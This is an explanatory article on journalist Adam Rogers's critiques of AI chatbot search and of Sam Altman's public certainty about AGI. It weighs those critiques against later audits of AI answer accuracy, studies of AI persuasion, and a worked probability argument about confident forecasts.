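# Adam Rogers on the culture and claims of tech and AI leaders

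## Who Adam Rogers is and whom he writes about

Adam Rogers is an American journalist who writes about science, technology and culture. He spent most of his career at the magazine Wired and has written two popular science books. At his next employer, the news site Business Insider, he began writing critically in 2023 about artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who sell it. He covered what technology executives promise, how they see themselves, and why the public goes along with them. Business Insider laid him off in May 2025, and he has since reported for Scientific American.

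Rogers is a reporter and has never worked as an AI researcher. His articles on the subject are essays and reported features for general readers, often funny and sometimes rude, and they don't form a systematic theory of AI risk. He writes them with a science reporter's habit of asking who has actually studied the question.

### Career

Rogers studied science, technology and society at Pomona College and earned a master's degree in science journalism at Boston University, according to *Adam Rogers*, a ScienceWriters conference biography. He then spent about nine years at Newsweek, where he covered politics as well as science and technology. The job left him little time to learn science, according to Knight Science Journalism at MIT (2015), a program that gives reporters a year at the university. Rogers was a fellow there in 2002 and 2003, and he remembers the reading most. During the fellowship,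 he heard that Wired wanted an editor who could handle science stories.

His biographies give different years for when he started at Wired. ScienceWriters gives 2004, while Sched's *Adam Rogers*, a 2016 event listing, gives 2003, which fits better with a fellowship that ended that year. He was articles editor, deputy editor and finally senior correspondent. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, announced his move to Insider after 18 years at the magazine. The notice is undated, but counting 18 years from either start date gives 2021 or 2022. Insider later resumed its older name, Business Insider.

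He covered a wide range of subjects there. Roush (2025), in *Senior tech correspondent Rogers among the BI layoffs*, lists articles on a new city that technology investors wanted to build north of San Francisco, on LED streetlights that had turned purple, and on whether brain parasites influence start-up culture. At Scientific American, Rogers has written about drone delivery, the troubles of American science, and Google DeepMind's work on robots.

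His first book, *Proof: The Science of Booze* (2014), was a New York Times bestseller. His second, *Full Spectrum* (2021), is about color, but part of it deals with how powerful people present the future, a subject he returned to when he later wrote about Silicon Valley. In 99% Invisible's *Full Spectrum*, a podcast episode about the book, Rogers describes the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Its architects wanted buildings that conveyed permanence and American dominance, so they covered metal and glass sheds with a plaster-like material, shaped it to look like Roman stone, and made the whole court white. Rogers reads the result as a message about who ran the country.

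### The dress and the fungus

In late February 2015, a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. A BuzzFeed post asking readers for their opinion drew more than 37 million hits within a few days, according to Science News' *The Dress divided the Internet, but it’s really about subtraction*.

Rogers was then Wired's science editor. He recalls on 99% Invisible that he didn't think much of the picture until the colleague beside him said it was obviously white, while he saw blue. Other outlets had already covered the meme, and he figured readers would next ask why people saw different colors.

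He could answer quickly because he had read up on color vision at MIT. Wired also consulted specialists, including Jay Neitz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington who had worked on individual differences in color vision for 30 years. According to Discover's *What Color Is This Dress?*, Neitz told Wired that this was one of the biggest differences he had seen. By February 27 Rogers was explaining the science on the New York radio station WNYC. The Wired article was called "The Science of Why No One Agrees on the Color of This Dress." A biography on the wine writer Natalie MacLean's site ranks it as the second-most-read thing on the entire internet that year, a claim that is hard to check. Roush more cautiously calls it "one of the most-read."

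Rogers explains on the podcast that the light reaching the eye from an object depends on both the color of its surface and the color of the light falling on it. The brain receives only the combination, so it unconsciously guesses the lighting, discounts it, and treats what remains as the object's color. Vision scientists call this ability color constancy, and it is why an egg under a red lamp still looks like an ordinary egg. The photograph of the dress gave poor clues about the lighting, so viewers whose brains assumed bright midday light saw a blue dress, while those whose brains assumed bluish shadow attributed the blue to the light and saw a white one.

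That account left much unexplained. Vision scientists writing in Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* admitted that the field's first explanations were incomplete, since people disagreed even when they looked at the same screen in the same conditions. Wellesley College's *New Research Explains Why People Saw “The Dress” Differently* reports a hypothesis from work involving the neuroscientist Bevil Conway that people used to blue daylight see white and gold, while people who live mostly under incandescent bulbs see blue and black. Rogers continued to cover the research in his book. His favorite experiment used the real dress, in a black room with tunable LED lamps. By removing some wavelengths from the light in a way viewers could not notice, the researchers could control which colors people reported.

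Rogers's method is to take something the public is already arguing about, find the research on it, and call the researchers. When he has more time, he also spends days with them. Yong (2011), in *Adam Rogers Shadows a Fungus Detective*, interviewed him about a Wired feature on a black fungus that coats buildings near whiskey distilleries. Rogers had come across a mention of the mycologist James Scott during a night of Googling, and read the papers on Scott's website. He held on to the idea for months until he thought of pitching it as a Sherlock Holmes story. He spent three twelve-hour days with Scott and filled a couple of notebooks. The feature won a science journalism award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science and led to *Proof*.

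In the interview, Rogers admits that his pitch suggested the fungus might matter to how whiskey is made, which it doesn't. His boss objected that the story had no ending, because Scott never found out how the fungus works. Rogers thought that was fine, since for him the interesting parts of science are the ones people don't know yet. He also admits to a small deception. The article says Scott clipped a sample from a branch, but Rogers clipped it himself and wanted to keep the first person out of the story. None of this is serious, but it shows a writer who looks for the frame early (a detective then, a con artist when he came to chatbots), and a good frame can suggest more than the evidence supports, as his pitch did.

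The method is also harder to apply to some claims about AI. As Rogers points out on the podcast, the dress exists and is blue, so anyone who doubts this can check the dress itself. People can check a chatbot's answer in much the same way, but a forecast that machines will outthink every human within ten years can't be tested like this, at least until the ten years are up. For such forecasts, a reporter has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the speaker's past predictions, independent experts' views, and what the speaker stands to gain.

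### Some terms

A large language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, and so does AI search, in which a model writes an answer to a query instead of only listing links.

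That procedure does not guarantee truth. Text that resembles what people usually write is often true, because people often write true things, but a model can produce a false sentence just as fluently. Researchers call these false sentences hallucinations. Rogers took this point from a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He quotes the team in his Business Insider article *ChatGPT is a robot con artist, and we’re suckers for trusting it* (2023) as saying that how likely a sentence is does not reliably indicate whether it is correct. Developers have since added further training and let models look things up, which both help, but models can still give fluent answers that are wrong.

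Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, which matters when someone announces that AGI is close. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some people use "superintelligence", a step beyond AGI, to mean AI more capable than any single human, while others use it to mean AI more capable than all humans together.

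The same executives also use "scale" in two senses. A startup scales by adding users and revenue, while an AI model scales when its developers make it larger and give it more data and computing power. Success at growing a startup is no evidence of what scaling an AI model will achieve.

### The executives and the investors

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spent years teaching startup founders how to pitch before he was promoting AGI. He did this as president of Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator. An accelerator takes in very young companies in batches, gives each a little money for a small share of the business, coaches the founders for a few months, and then presents them to investors.

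In February 2023, Google, led by Sundar Pichai, and Microsoft, led by Satya Nadella, announced that they would put chatbots into their search engines. Rogers's con-artist article is about that decision, and it names both companies but neither chief executive.

Elon Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, and co-founded OpenAI. Peter Thiel is an investor, a former chief executive of the payments company PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, as The New Republic notes. Musk and Thiel worked together at PayPal, and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested early in SpaceX and several of Musk's other companies. Fortune (2024) described how members of the same network moved into government after the 2024 election, when Donald Trump chose Musk to run a cost-cutting effort and named David Sacks, another PayPal colleague, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

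Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He is the most prominent advocate of techno-optimism, the view that technological growth is the main source of human progress and should face few restraints.

Thiel and Andreessen are venture capitalists. A venture capitalist raises a fund, mostly from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young companies that are likely to fail. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Ten go bust and nine just return the money. For the fund to triple its $100 million, the last company has to bring in $255 million, or 51 times what the fund paid. The investor therefore has little reason to back a founder who expects to build a solid medium-sized business. A founder who might change the world is a better bet, even if success is unlikely, because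 the fund can lose at most $5 million on any one company.

Founders have their own reasons to sound sure. Suppose a founder needs $10 million. If investors value the company at $40 million before they put the money in, they get 20 percent of it. If a more exciting forecast persuades them that it is worth $90 million, they get only 10 percent, and the founder keeps the difference. The same forecast helps to recruit engineers, who often take part of their pay in shares, and to attract the next round of investors. This can make the forecast more likely to come true, since a company with more money and better engineers has a better chance of building what it promised.

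Investors also profit from disagreeing with everyone else. If the whole market expects a company to succeed, its shares are already expensive, so the large gains go to people who were right when most others were wrong. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) groups Thiel, Musk and Andreessen together because, on its account, all three believe they have the judgment to see through conventional thinking. In venture capital, that belief can be very profitable. It is much less clear whether the habit of disagreeing helps in politics or in forecasting the future of AI. A few big wins in a field with many investors are partly luck, and people who made equally bold bets and lost aren't asked for their views on society.

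None of this makes a confident forecast false. A founder with a financial interest in AGI may also know more about it than almost anyone else, and would probably sound confident either way. The incentive is a reason to look for other evidence before believing the forecast, but it can't replace that evidence. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from James Pethokoukis's pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, takes roughly this approach to an Altman essay on superintelligence. It calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but treats the essay as serious and worth reading.

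### The articles that matter here

Rogers's writing on these people starts with two articles on chatbot search from February 2023. The second is the con-artist piece, which Turner (2023) credits to him in *You're a sucker if you trust ChatGPT*, an Insider newsletter of February 19. Late in 2024 he published an essay on Altman's many public statements. In another Business Insider article, he ties the rightward turn of the American tech industry to Thiel's thinking. For Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* (2025), he asked half a dozen aerospace engineers about Musk's plans for a giant reusable rocket. That article is the closest he has come to treating an executive's promise the way he treated the dress, though it has little to do with AI.

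## 2023: the promise of chatbot search

Google and Microsoft announced their chatbots a day apart. On February 6, 2023, Pichai (2023) introduced Bard, which would combine a language model with information from the web, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. He also promised that Google's search engine would soon "distill complex information and multiple perspectives into easy-to-digest formats." His example was whether the piano or the guitar is easier to learn, which has no one right answer and normally takes some reading. The next day, Microsoft (2023) launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, and Nadella said that AI would change every category of software, starting with search. The company estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches went unanswered because search engines are good at finding websites but often fall short on anything more complex.

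Rogers almost certainly wrote an article published that same week that told readers not to trust any of this. His con-artist article followed a week later. Turner credits him only with the con-artist article, but the earlier one is probably his too because the con-artist article opens with him recalling that he had "fretted" about the same announcements a few days after they came out.

### The case against a single answer

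In the search article, Rogers starts by distinguishing two kinds of search. In a known-item search, someone wants one fact, such as Madonna's age or the most popular dog breed. Rogers thinks Google already handles these well. In an exploratory search, people don't yet know what they need to know. Someone who wants to understand the Thirty Years' War, or choose a phone, tries some keywords, skims the results, picks up better terms and tries again.

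Rogers thinks chatbots would do the most harm in exploratory search, because it relies partly on the searcher's own judgment. People who have used the web for years can often tell that a page looks dodgy, even if they couldn't explain why, and they skip it. A chatbot reads the pages for them and gives them a paragraph, so they never see warning signs such as an ugly layout or an odd web address.

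He also points out that educated readers treat competent prose, links and expert quotes as signs that a writer knows the subject. Those signs used to be fairly reliable, since writing a clear page about wiring a light switch took effort and some knowledge of wiring. They no longer are, because a language model writes equally clear sentences whether or not they are true.

He supports the argument with Google's own research. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, called language models "dilettantes" that don't truly understand the world, are prone to hallucinating, and can't back up their statements with documents. They meant that a model that learns from sequences of words picks up the claim that the sky is blue, but not which documents contain it, so it can't show where the claim came from or how reliable the source was. When they asked a language model about the health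 benefits and risks of red wine, it produced a coherent answer with no references. They wanted answers that drew on authoritative sources, showed those sources, avoided bias, covered different perspectives and used plain words.

Rogers quotes the paper accurately but presents it as a detailed statement of what Google wanted. A footnote on its first page describes it as a research proposal, not a roadmap for any product. The paper proposed replacing the search index with a single model trained to find documents, write answers and cite its sources. Google instead kept its ordinary search system for AI Overviews, the summaries it now puts above many search results. That system finds pages, and a language model then writes from them and links to them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The "dilettante" charge was about models that answer from memory, so it already fit the new Bing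 less well than the original ChatGPT.

The ivermectin example has a similar weakness. Microsoft had trained a model on life sciences papers, and someone on the social network Mastodon asked its demo whether ivermectin, a drug for parasites, works against COVID-19. The model wrongly answered "yes." Rogers notes that it failed even at a known-item search, which is the easy kind. But the demo wasn't Bing, and one wrong answer isn't enough to tell how often a search product fails.

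Rogers had better support than one anecdote. He had interviewed several computer scientists outside Google for an earlier article on the state of online search, and he reports that they all advised against the idea.

### How accurate the answers turned out to be

Rogers predicted that chatbots would "elide the sources they're drawing on." He was wrong, and he could have known it at the time, because Microsoft's launch post had promised that the new Bing "cites all its sources." Links have since become a normal part of AI search. Rogers looks better on the more important question of whether the linked pages support the answers.

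*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), is one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news. The EBU and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, which put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers and included claims that the linked page didn't support and answers with no source. Twenty percent had significant accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other assistants.

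These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary user. The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, an instruction that few people give and that may have caused some of the bad citations. The graders also worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were summarizing. And the assistants were improving, at least in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in this one.

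The results for individual questions fit Rogers's distinction fairly well. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU journalists found significant problems in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The exception is the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, at 47 percent. This is clearly a known-item question, but the number kept changing as reports came in. Rogers didn't consider how quickly a fact goes out of date, which seems to matter about as much as how complicated the question is.

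For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages didn't support 11 percent of the claims. About 4 percent conflicted with the cited page, and for the other 7 percent the researchers found nothing on the subject in the text they could retrieve. The cited sites were, on average, more credible than the other results on the first page.

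The test closest to the ivermectin example had much less favorable results. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 57 percent of the statements that cited them. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared on none of the cited pages.

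Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model score the Overviews against physician-written lists of what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. In a separate check, the model agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. The Overviews earned 54 percent of the available points for accuracy and 22 percent for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22 percent of the Overviews made it.

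Averaging the two audits would be a mistake because they used different kinds of questions and different methods to decide what counts as support. Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions, typically about 31 words, while trending searches are mostly short. A reasonable guess is that Overviews are fairly faithful to their sources on popular topics and much less so on complicated medical questions, where mistakes do more harm.

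Neither audit measured how well people would have done with the old list of links, but NPR, the American public broadcaster, came closer. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, whose researchers wrote questions based on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), six chatbots answered 30 questions each and failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 percent, while four search engines failed 18 times out of 120, or 15 percent. The standard for the search engines was lenient, because NPR counted a search as a failure only if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

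This goes against one of Rogers's firmest predictions. He argued that if algorithms were any good at spotting misinformation, conspiracy movements such as QAnon would be less of a problem, and that AI in search "isn't going to be a lie detector." Chatbots are now better than a page of links at detecting state propaganda. His prediction holds up better for the summaries above search results, which are closest to what he was writing about. They failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's failed on most of the questions where one appeared.

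Other evidence also argues against trusting chatbots to handle propaganda. Euronews published *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) a month before NPR's test. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but miss the context, in ways that lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy. The models also still depend on human fact-checkers. Abu-Fadel reports research in which they rejected 93 percent of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of those that no fact-checker had covered.

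### Why people would believe it anyway

By the time Rogers wrote the con-artist article for Business Insider, he had fresh mistakes to point to. Google's own advertisement for Bard had shown it getting an answer wrong, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, noted that Microsoft's demo was full of errors and suggested that the product might be among the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far. Rogers therefore took it as settled that the bots were unreliable and asked why people would believe them anyway. (He added that they "are not actually intelligent," which has aged badly given what AI can do now, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

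Rogers admits that nobody really knows why people believe anything, but offers some guesses. One is authority. People have learned to trust Google, so a false statement in its results gets more credit than the same statement in a Facebook post. Joe Vitriol, a political scientist at Lehigh University, told him that naive users might give a bot credibility that they wouldn't give a person. Vitriol also expected people to accept the answers that fit their existing beliefs, as they do with any other source.

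These two guesses are in tension, because a trusted brand can't mislead people very far if they mostly accept what they already believed. Both could still be true if authority matters most where people have no prior opinion. For example, few people have strong views on how to wire a light switch, so they may accept an answer because it comes from Google.

Surveys suggest that people do treat chatbots as authoritative. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. That is a lot of trust in tools with this error rate. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news brands they cited, so some of the authority comes from those brands, which Rogers didn't expect. He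 feared that bots would hide their sources, but it may be worse if they cite a respected source that doesn't support the claim.

Rogers's main experimental evidence comes from a Stanford University preprint, later published as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one short message, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to read a message from OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, one written by an ordinary person, an AI message that a person had chosen from five, or a neutral text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. The third experiment compared only AI messages with neutral texts. The table gives the change in support, in points,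 compared with people who read the neutral text.

| Policy | Participants | AI message | Human message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 1,203 | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| One of four policies, including a carbon tax | 1,610 | +3.2 | none used |

Rogers reports that the AI and human messages worked about equally well. Readers also thought whoever wrote the AI messages was better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. He found these ratings the most interesting part, because the quality that made the bot less human seemed to make it more convincing.

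His account is more dramatic than the results, though. He jokes that the chatbots, like the Terminator, did not stop until the subjects were convinced, but the average shift was two to four points out of 100. He also writes about people who "preferred" the chatbot articles, but each participant read only one message, so none could compare them. The researchers warn that their analysis can't establish that the calm, factual tone caused the persuasion.

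More importantly, the experiment doesn't answer Rogers's question, which was why people trust a machine they know is untrustworthy. In the assault-weapons experiment, 94 percent of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. For ethical reasons, Bai and colleagues also didn't test false messages. They found that a language model could write a persuasive paragraph about as well as a member of the public, which was news in 2022 but has little to do with why people believe a search engine's mistakes. They did find some support for Vitriol's view, since the AI messages moved people more if they already leaned toward the policy.

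Later findings on AI persuasion are mixed. Rogers suspected that a bot would be more convincing because it talks like a person and uses the word "I." Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The Stanford team had thought that human experts might still beat AI, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the opposite. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can influence behavior as well as opinions.

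More evidence supports the general worry about AI persuasion now than when Rogers raised it. It is less clear how far the worry applies to search, because Bai and colleagues told their model to be as persuasive as possible, and a summary of search results has a different purpose.

### Whether anyone checks

Rogers worried most that users would know about the errors and not care. They would accept a bot that was right most of the time, until an error sent them to the wrong airport or led them to install a light switch badly and burn the house down.

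Rogers gets a deeper explanation from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote a paper called "Explanation as Orgasm." Gopnik suggests that people have one mental system for wondering why things are as they are and another for arriving at explanations, and that the pleasure of arriving at an explanation rewards them for wondering. But people can feel that pleasure without doing the work, as when they wake at 3 a.m. with what seems like a brilliant insight, write it down, and find in the morning that it's nonsense. Rogers thinks a chatbot's fluent answer can set off the same feeling and make people forget what they were asking.

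It's a nice idea, but his evidence for it is thin. He says himself that researchers have conflicting findings on whether simple or detailed explanations are more appealing.

Rogers was largely right about users' behavior. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent and increased searches that ended without any click by 33 percent. Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The paper's title, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, is almost exactly what Rogers predicted. So the links he didn't expect have helped less than they might have.

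But not clicking isn't always lazy. If one answer in ten is wrong and checking takes two minutes, a user has to spend about 20 minutes to catch one mistake. That is a bad deal for a question about dog breeds and a good one for a question about house wiring. The field experiment is also awkward for the idea from Gopnik, because people who saw Overviews didn't report being any more satisfied. If easy answers feel so good, one would expect at least some increase. (A survey may well miss a feeling that lasts a few seconds, so this isn't decisive.)

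Rogers's most alarming warning in the search article was that chatbot search could obliterate useful online information forever. Nothing like that has happened, but many of the sites that write the information depend on advertising, and the missing clicks reduce their income. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, and the case of a travel blog, The Planet D, that shut down after its traffic fell by 90 percent. If enough sites shut down, the models will have less to summarize.

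Rogers closes the con-artist article by citing the philosopher William Clifford, who argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that people should earn their beliefs by patient investigation and not by suppressing their doubts. Clifford considered this a duty to others because beliefs are common property, passed from one generation to the next. He thought the habit of asking questions rightly and the methods for answering them deserve preserving more than a set of accepted statements does. Rogers concludes that people should not ask bots for easy answers.

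Clifford's standard is too demanding if taken literally, because nobody can investigate everything they believe. Rogers himself relies on a political scientist, a sociologist and a psychologist for much of the con-artist article. A more workable standard is to check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. AI search currently makes that harder than it should be. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6 percent of Overviews on high-risk health questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4 percent on low-risk ones. They also found that an Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, so a user who follows every link may confirm that the summary matches its sources and still get a wrong answer.

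## Late 2024: reading Sam Altman's public record

After writing in 2023 about a product that anyone could try, Rogers published a Business Insider essay in late 2024 on the mind of Sam Altman. For it, he read hundreds of thousands of Altman's public words and listened to about 40 hours of interviews. Altman declined to discuss the essay with him.

Rogers concluded that Altman preaches two beliefs, certainty and scale. Rogers credits him with modesty and candor but finds him vague about what AI is for. Altman expressed certainty again in January 2025, when he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (Altman, 2025).

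One worry about the method is that many of Altman's older posts are advice to startup founders, and almost everyone who writes such advice sounds sure. Without an interview, Rogers couldn't ask how much of it Altman would apply to AI, but Altman had partly answered that in 2020. He posted his notes for an old talk on how founders get ideas, and added that he now thought mostly about AI and was struck by how much of the talk still applied. In the paragraphs he singled out, he advised founders to seek out optimists, avoid people who belittle their ambitions, and trust their own radical ideas about the world in 20 years. So it seems fair to read the startup advice as a guide to how he thinks about AI.

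### Certainty, with the missing lines put back

Rogers quotes Altman's 2019 post "How To Be Successful," which gives 13 pieces of advice. The second is to "have almost too much self-belief." Altman writes that the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion." He also remembers the "look of absolute certainty" on Elon Musk's face when Musk talked about sending rockets to Mars, which Altman decided was the benchmark for conviction.

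Rogers turns the line about delusion into advice, although Altman wrote it as a description of people he knew. That is a small liberty, since Altman's next sentence is "Cultivate this early." More seriously, Rogers omits a passage a few paragraphs later in which Altman writes that self-belief "must be balanced with self-awareness." Altman says there that he used to avoid criticism and now tries to start by assuming it's true, and that truth-seeking separates self-belief from self-delusion. Rogers's readers wouldn't know that Altman had drawn this distinction.

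Rogers also quotes Altman's "The Strength of Being Misunderstood" (2020), which advises people to accept low status now in exchange for high status later. Altman writes that the usual way to do this is to be right about an important bet that most people reject. He adds that being misunderstood is a strength "as long as you are right." This condition makes the advice true but hard to use, because a misunderstood founder feels much the same whether right or wrong.

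Other posts support Rogers more. In a 2020 guide for investors, Altman notes that the successful founders he has funded all believed they were certain to succeed eventually. He doesn't say whether the founders who failed were just as certain. If they were, certainty doesn't help an investor tell the two groups apart. Altman also describes Y Combinator's experiment in funding founders who seemed good but had no ideas. He thinks all of those companies failed.

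In another post that year, Altman wrote that the best AI researchers he now worked with differed from founders in their self-belief. This surprised him, because he had assumed it was very high in great people everywhere. That suggests the certainty comes from startup culture and that people don't need it to be right about science.

### What a confident forecast is worth

As an argument, the case against trusting Altman's certainty comes to something like this:

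1. Startup culture teaches founders to project certainty, whatever their real chances.
2. Altman is a founder, and he has taught other founders to do it.
3. So he would probably sound certain about AGI whether or not he was right.
4. So the fact that he sounds certain says little about whether he is right.

Altman would probably object to the first premise. His advice on selling is to "genuinely believe in what you're selling," and he writes that selling snake oil feels awful. This is a good answer to anyone who calls him a fraud, but it gives little reason to believe the forecast. If investors favor people who sincerely expect to change the world, many of those people will still be wrong.

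A made-up example shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 20 percent chance before hearing from the leader who makes it, and leaders like this one sound certain 95 percent of the time when they are right and 90 percent when they are wrong. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, 200 are right, and the leader sounds certain about 190 of them. The other 800 are wrong, and the leader sounds certain about 720. So 190 of the 910 confident forecasts come true, which is about 21 percent, or about one percentage point above the reader's original estimate.

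Doubt is much more informative, given the same numbers. The leader hedges on 10 of the right forecasts and 80 of the wrong ones, so a hedged forecast has only an 11 percent chance of coming true. If Rogers is right about Altman, people should pay more attention to Altman's doubts than to his confident claims.

The result depends heavily on the 90 percent figure. If the leader sounded certain about only half of the wrong forecasts, a confident forecast would have a 32 percent chance of coming true. Altman does hedge. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reports that he stepped in to calm online rumors that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI. Two weeks earlier, he had written that the company knew how to build it, so he had helped create the excitement he was calming. Altman is less consistently certain in Nolan's account than in Rogers's essay,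 and 90 percent may be too high for him.

More importantly, the argument is a reason to discount Altman's testimony, but it doesn't refute his forecast. Suppose the reader, now at 21 percent, finds independent evidence that is five times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. The probability then rises to about 57 percent, regardless of Altman's manner.

### Two kinds of scale

Rogers is right that Altman loves scale. In his guide for investors, Altman says the "central learning" of his career is that people should scale up whatever is working. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, he faults other venture capital firms for not building something that "gets better the bigger it gets." In a 2023 list of lessons, he writes, "Compounding exponentials are magic."

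But treating scale as one belief overlooks a large difference between businesses and AI models. The businesses Altman likes have network effects and low marginal costs, so each new user makes the service more useful to the others and costs little to serve. Growth gets easier as these companies get bigger, whereas improving a model by scaling it gets harder. In "Three Observations," from February 2025, Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That means each equal step up in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the last. If going from $10 million to $100 million buys one step, the next takes $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion.

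Altman argues that continued spending is justified because the value of each further step grows "super-exponentially." If every step multiplied a model's value by exactly ten, value in this example would rise in proportion to spending. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier itself keeps rising, so that eventually each step is worth more than it costs. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

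These two claims don't have equal support. Altman can point to scaling laws, which are measured relationships between resources and performance, and he says they hold over many orders of magnitude. He offers no comparable measurement for the claim that value grows super-exponentially. If a founder's faith in growth has influenced the case for AI, it has probably influenced that claim.

Rogers conflates the two kinds of scale when he presents them as one creed, though Altman encourages this by describing both in the same language of exponentials and emergent behavior. The attitude may well have carried over from startups to AI, but the scaling laws don't depend on it.

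Altman hasn't always argued for bigger models. Mind Matters' *The age of improving giant AI models like ChatGPT is over* (2023) quotes him telling an MIT audience that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways." Rogers reported that superintelligence would need a new architecture, or basic design. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said that the debate over how far text models can go is over. "It is going to go to AGI," he says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman has the same reasons as Altman to sound sure, and AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so Rogers could still be right about the architecture.

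An essay about superintelligence can also confuse intelligence with sentience, the capacity to feel. Altman forecasts what AI systems will be able to do, such as write software or make discoveries. A system could outperform every living mathematician without feeling anything, so if Rogers's essay leaves readers doubting that a machine could become sentient, that doubt alone is no reason to doubt Altman's forecasts.

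His complaint about vagueness holds up better. In September 2025, Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might figure out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth. Earlier that year he had written that "with superintelligence, we can do anything else." A reasonable defense is that nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, and Altman himself compares AI to the transistor. He can also be quite specific, as when he described a future software agent that could handle tasks lasting up to a couple of days but would need a lot of supervision. Still, he wants to build a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and "anything else" is a weak justification for a project that large.

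### A few thousand days

Rogers writes that Altman "promised" superintelligence within thousands of days. The forecast comes from Altman (2024), *The Intelligence Age*, which he posted on September 23 of that year. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quotes Altman as writing that "it is possible" we will have superintelligence in "a few thousand days (!)" and that "it may take longer," but that he was confident we would get there. Morris (2024) kept the hedge in the headline, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*.

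Counting from that date, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. If "a few" can mean four, the deadline is September 2035. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026, so the forecast is still open. It's hard to see how it could ever be proved wrong, since Altman allowed for more time and didn't say what would count as superintelligence.

Some of his other forecasts are easier to check.

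| Made | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Helion, a fusion company he invests in, has "a clear path to net electricity by 2024" | Missed |
| January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Early at best |
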